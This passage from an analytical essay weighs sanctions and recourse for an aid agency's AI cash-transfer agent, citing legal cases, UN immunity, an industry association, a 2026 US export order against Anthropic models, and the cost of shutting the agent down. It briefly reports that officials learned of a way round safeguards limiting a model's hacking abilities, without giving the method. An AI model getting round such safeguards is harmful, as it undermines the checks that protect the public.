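Home-state AI laws would rarely cover a wrongful refusal abroad, but an ordinary court in the home state might still hear a negligence claim. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue Vedanta, a mining group then based in London, over pollution from a copper mine. The court accepted that they might not get justice in Zambia, because they were too poor to pay for such a complex case and few lawyers there could handle it. Vedanta later settled without admitting liability. This is encouraging for the cash programme, since a weak local legal system counted in favour of hearing the case in London. A claim would still need a law firm willing to work for years without pay, and firms are more likely to do that for a thousand families than for one.

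Rohingya survivors have had less help from American law. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* describes a suit by two women who allege that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages in Myanmar. They have asked the full federal appeals court to rehear the case. The obstacle is Section 230, a law that protects internet companies from most claims over what their users post. It would probably not protect the aid agency, because a refusal is the agency's own decision, not a user's post.

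International law offers even less. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* points out that there is no central enforcement mechanism, that companies' human-rights commitments are voluntary, and that an AI agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state. A family would therefore have to rely on some country's courts.

If a UN body were the deployer, even those routes would normally be closed. In October 2010, sewage from a UN peacekeeping base contaminated a Haitian river with cholera. The epidemic killed almost 10,000 people and made around 800,000 ill. About 5,000 victims filed claims with the UN in 2011. In 2013 the UN refused to consider the claims, saying that doing so would mean reviewing political and policy matters.

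The victims then sued in New York. A treaty of 1946 gives the UN immunity from every form of legal process unless it waives that protection. The same treaty requires the UN to provide some way of settling private claims, and the victims argued that it had lost its immunity by failing to do so. A federal court rejected the argument in 2015, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Both held that the immunity did not depend on whether the UN had met this requirement.

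That December the UN's secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, apologised and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help its victims. In 2020, UN human-rights experts complained that the UN had raised only about 5 percent of the money.

Without this immunity, a hostile government could use its own courts to seize aid money or jail UN staff. But if WFP ran the cash agent, a wrongly refused family would depend on whatever complaint procedure WFP chose to offer. A private charity normally has no comparable protection. Donors could give families better recourse against a UN body by making an independent claims panel a condition of the grant. The UN body would agree in advance to pay what the panel awards, but would keep its immunity in court.

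### Expulsion from an industry body

The system for penalising private security companies depends on their losing contracts. In 2007 guards from Blackwater, an American company protecting diplomats, killed 17 people in Nisour Square in Baghdad. An American court convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020. Governments, companies and campaigners agreed on a code of conduct in 2010 and set up an association in Geneva in 2013 to apply it. The three groups have equal numbers of seats on its board. The association certifies and monitors members, receives complaints, and can suspend or expel a company.

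Expulsion harms a company if its important customers require membership. The US State Department made membership a condition of its largest contracts for protecting diplomats, and Swiss law requires security companies that work abroad from Switzerland to adhere to the code. A company that lost its membership could therefore lose business without anyone having to prove in court that it committed a crime in a war zone.

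By 2013 more than 700 companies had signed the code, which required little of them, but only 135 became founding members of the association, which charged fees and monitored its members. Russia's Wagner Group, whose clients did not ask for a certificate, did not join. The association also cannot make a member pay damages.

Something similar might work for aid agencies that deploy AI agents, because a small number of governments provide much of their money. If ten ministries funded only members of an association, an expelled agency would lose most of its income. A company that sells lending agents to local banks could ignore the arrangement. Expulsion would also be hard on families in districts where only one agency works. The association would need milder penalties, such as barring a member from new AI projects while letting it continue its existing payments. It would also have to give outsiders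 enough votes to stop members from protecting each other.

### The American order that withdrew two models

Outsiders with the power to stop an agent may use that power for purposes unrelated to the people the agent serves. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees.

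Americans lost access as well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. It received the order at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline that night. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

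*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the US government first restored access to Mythos for more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies in late June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable users around the world regained access the next day. An aid agency that ran its cash agent on Fable 5 would have lost the agent for more than two weeks, without warning and without having done anything wrong.

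Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Officials said they had learned of a way round the safeguards that limit Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed only capabilities that other public models also have. Transformer's opinion piece *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration may have wanted to punish a company it had been feuding with. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought limits on their use for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kahn also quotes people who thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

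The evidence does not establish the motive. On either account, the dispute was about American security and American politics, and the order made no exception for hospitals or aid programmes abroad. The order did give the government more influence over Anthropic, which said afterwards that it would let federal authorities test new frontier models before release. Other governments may find it harder to get the same access. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that Washington had not published its framework for such models by October and that it might restrict sharing them with foreign governments.

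A company can also cut off an agent for commercial reasons. Capital Business reports that in October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms and effectively blocked providers of general-purpose AI services, which led to an investigation.

The aid agency can prepare for both dangers by keeping a second model from another company, preferably in another country, and running the auditor's test applications on it before an emergency. The agency could then switch models within hours. It would also need a way to reach families that does not depend on one messaging company.

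### Who bears the cost when donors suspend aid

Donors' strongest sanction is to stop aid, and they have used it on food aid. In 2023 the US government's aid agency, USAID, and WFP found that people were stealing large amounts of food meant for Ethiopians. The agencies stopped deliveries to Tigray in the spring. In June they extended the stop to the whole country, where about 20 million people needed food aid. Deliveries resumed in stages between August and December, after both agencies had tightened their controls and the Ethiopian government had agreed to changes in how aid organisations select recipients.

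By August, Tigrayan officials had attributed more than 1,400 deaths to hunger since the suspension began. Nobody can say how many of those people would have lived if the food aid had continued, because Tigray was also suffering from drought and the effects of the war. The suspension deprived officials of the income from selling stolen wheat by the lorryload, but the people who went without food, such as displaced families, had not stolen it.

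WFP's 2019 suspension in Yemen was better targeted, because it covered only Sanaa city and exempted the most vulnerable people there. But it still withheld food from residents to influence their rulers, who had other sources of food.

Both suspensions had a serious argument behind them. If donors always keep paying, thieves have no reason to stop, and voters at home may end the programme. But a donor can also reduce theft by delivering through a different partner or giving smaller rations more often. It should try these before it stops feeding people, and decide beforehand which groups it will continue to feed.

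### Shutting down the cash agent for 30 days

An overseer who wants to switch off an AI agent faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an audit finds that the cash agent wrongly refuses 2 percent of the 40,000 households each month, so 800 households lose a total of $48,000 a month. The foreign ministry then orders the agency to shut the agent down for 30 days while engineers repair it.

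Staff take over the eligibility checks. At 15 minutes per case, about nineteen people can handle 600 cases a day. If they work all 30 days, they finish 18,000 cases. The other 22,000 households get no decision, and $1.32 million goes unpaid. If the staff work only 20 of the 30 days, 28,000 households and $1.68 million go unpaid.

Even on the better figure, the shutdown leaves 27.5 times as many households without money as the agent's errors did. A perfect repair would save wrongly refused households $48,000 a month, so it would take more than two years to make up for the shutdown's $1.32 million cost.

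The agency could instead review only the refusals. If the agent refuses 2,400 households in all, the same staff can review them all in four days, while the agent continues to approve the other 37,600. The 800 wrongly refused households would be paid a few days late, provided the staff caught every error.

The agency could also stop the agent and keep paying everyone on last month's list. If the 1,600 correctly refused households were all on it, this would cost an extra $96,000. It would be a poor permanent rule, but for a month it would be far less harmful than leaving 22,000 families with nothing. New applicants would still have to wait.

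### What the sums leave out

These figures count only missed payments. They give every $60 loss the same weight, although the agent's errors may fall on the same 800 families every month. A family that misses a year's payments loses $720 and may have sold its goats or taken a child out of school. Spreading a smaller loss over more people can do less harm, but that is unlikely when 22,000 households go a month without food money.

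The agency should stop the agent immediately if thieves gain control of it and redirect its payments, because up to $2.4 million could go missing in one batch. A data leak can be worse. If the agent were sending the locations of households in district B to an armed group, taking four days to review the case before stopping it would leave those households exposed for four more days, and no later payment could undo the harm.

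The sums also leave out deterrence. An agency that knows the ministry will never shut anything down may spend less on testing. But a threat to leave 22,000 families unpaid is hard to believe, particularly after the ministry has seen the results once. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator whose only penalty is drastic will seldom use it, and that companies know this. They recommended a range of penalties that starts with persuasion and becomes more severe if a company does not cooperate.

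### Sanctions that keep the payments going

For the cash programme, a range of this kind might look as follows.

| Finding | Response | Who imposes it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrongful refusal | Pay the arrears and search for similar cases | The agency | The agency's reserve |
| More than 5 percent of sampled refusals are wrong | Let the agent approve, but have staff decide every refusal | The agency, as the grant requires | The agency, for extra staff time |
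| The agency hides errors or misses a deadline for repairs | Withhold part of its overhead and publish the finding | The ministry | The agency's head office |
| It does so again | Move the programme to another agency, which starts before the first one leaves | The ministry, with other donors | The first agency, and families if the handover goes badly |
| Theft or a data leak is under way | Switch off the agent at once and pay from the last list that staff verified | Whoever can act first | New applicants, who wait, and the agency |

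The example calls for the second response because 800 of the 2,400 refusals are wrong. An overseer can use the last response without trying the others first. Even if the agency has a perfect record, the overseer should base that decision on how fast the harm is growing and whether anyone can reverse it.

Fines should come out of the agency's overhead, the part of a grant that pays for its headquarters. If overhead is 7 percent of the $28.8 million that the programme pays out each year, it is about $2 million. Suppose the agency saves $120,000 a year by not reviewing refusals, and an audit has a 50 percent chance of discovering this. The penalty would have to exceed $240,000, about 12 percent of the overhead, to make the neglect unprofitable. If discovery were certain, a penalty just above $120,000 would be enough. Better audits therefore allow smaller penalties. This matters for a charity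 because cutting its overhead too far could leave it unable to pay the staff who check the agent.

The ministry could put the withheld money into a fund for the families, so that the penalty also helped repair the harm. But families should not have to wait for the penalty. The agency could set aside a reserve each year equal to 1 percent of the payments budget, or $288,000. Paying 800 households for three missed months, plus $30 each towards their debts, would cost $168,000. The reserve must be additional to the payments budget, because otherwise the compensation would come out of other poor families' payments.

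Individuals need separate treatment. A manager who falsified the error rate should be dismissed, and an employee who sold the list of names should be prosecuted if a court can try the case without exposing the families again. An engineer who wrote a confusing instruction in good faith should help correct it rather than be dismissed, because staff would stop reporting honest mistakes if those mistakes ended careers.

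None of these measures would punish the commander in district B if his men took the money outside the shops. The ministry could ask for sanctions on him personally, and the agency could change the place or day of payment. The agency should not be fined for a theft it reported promptly, because it might not report the next one.

The threat to replace the agency also depends on another organisation being willing to work in district B. There may be none, and the agency will know it. The ministry could pay a second organisation a small retainer to keep staff trained and permits current, and let it run the programme in a few villages. This would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong, but without a replacement ready, the ministry could dismiss the agency only by abandoning 10,000 households.
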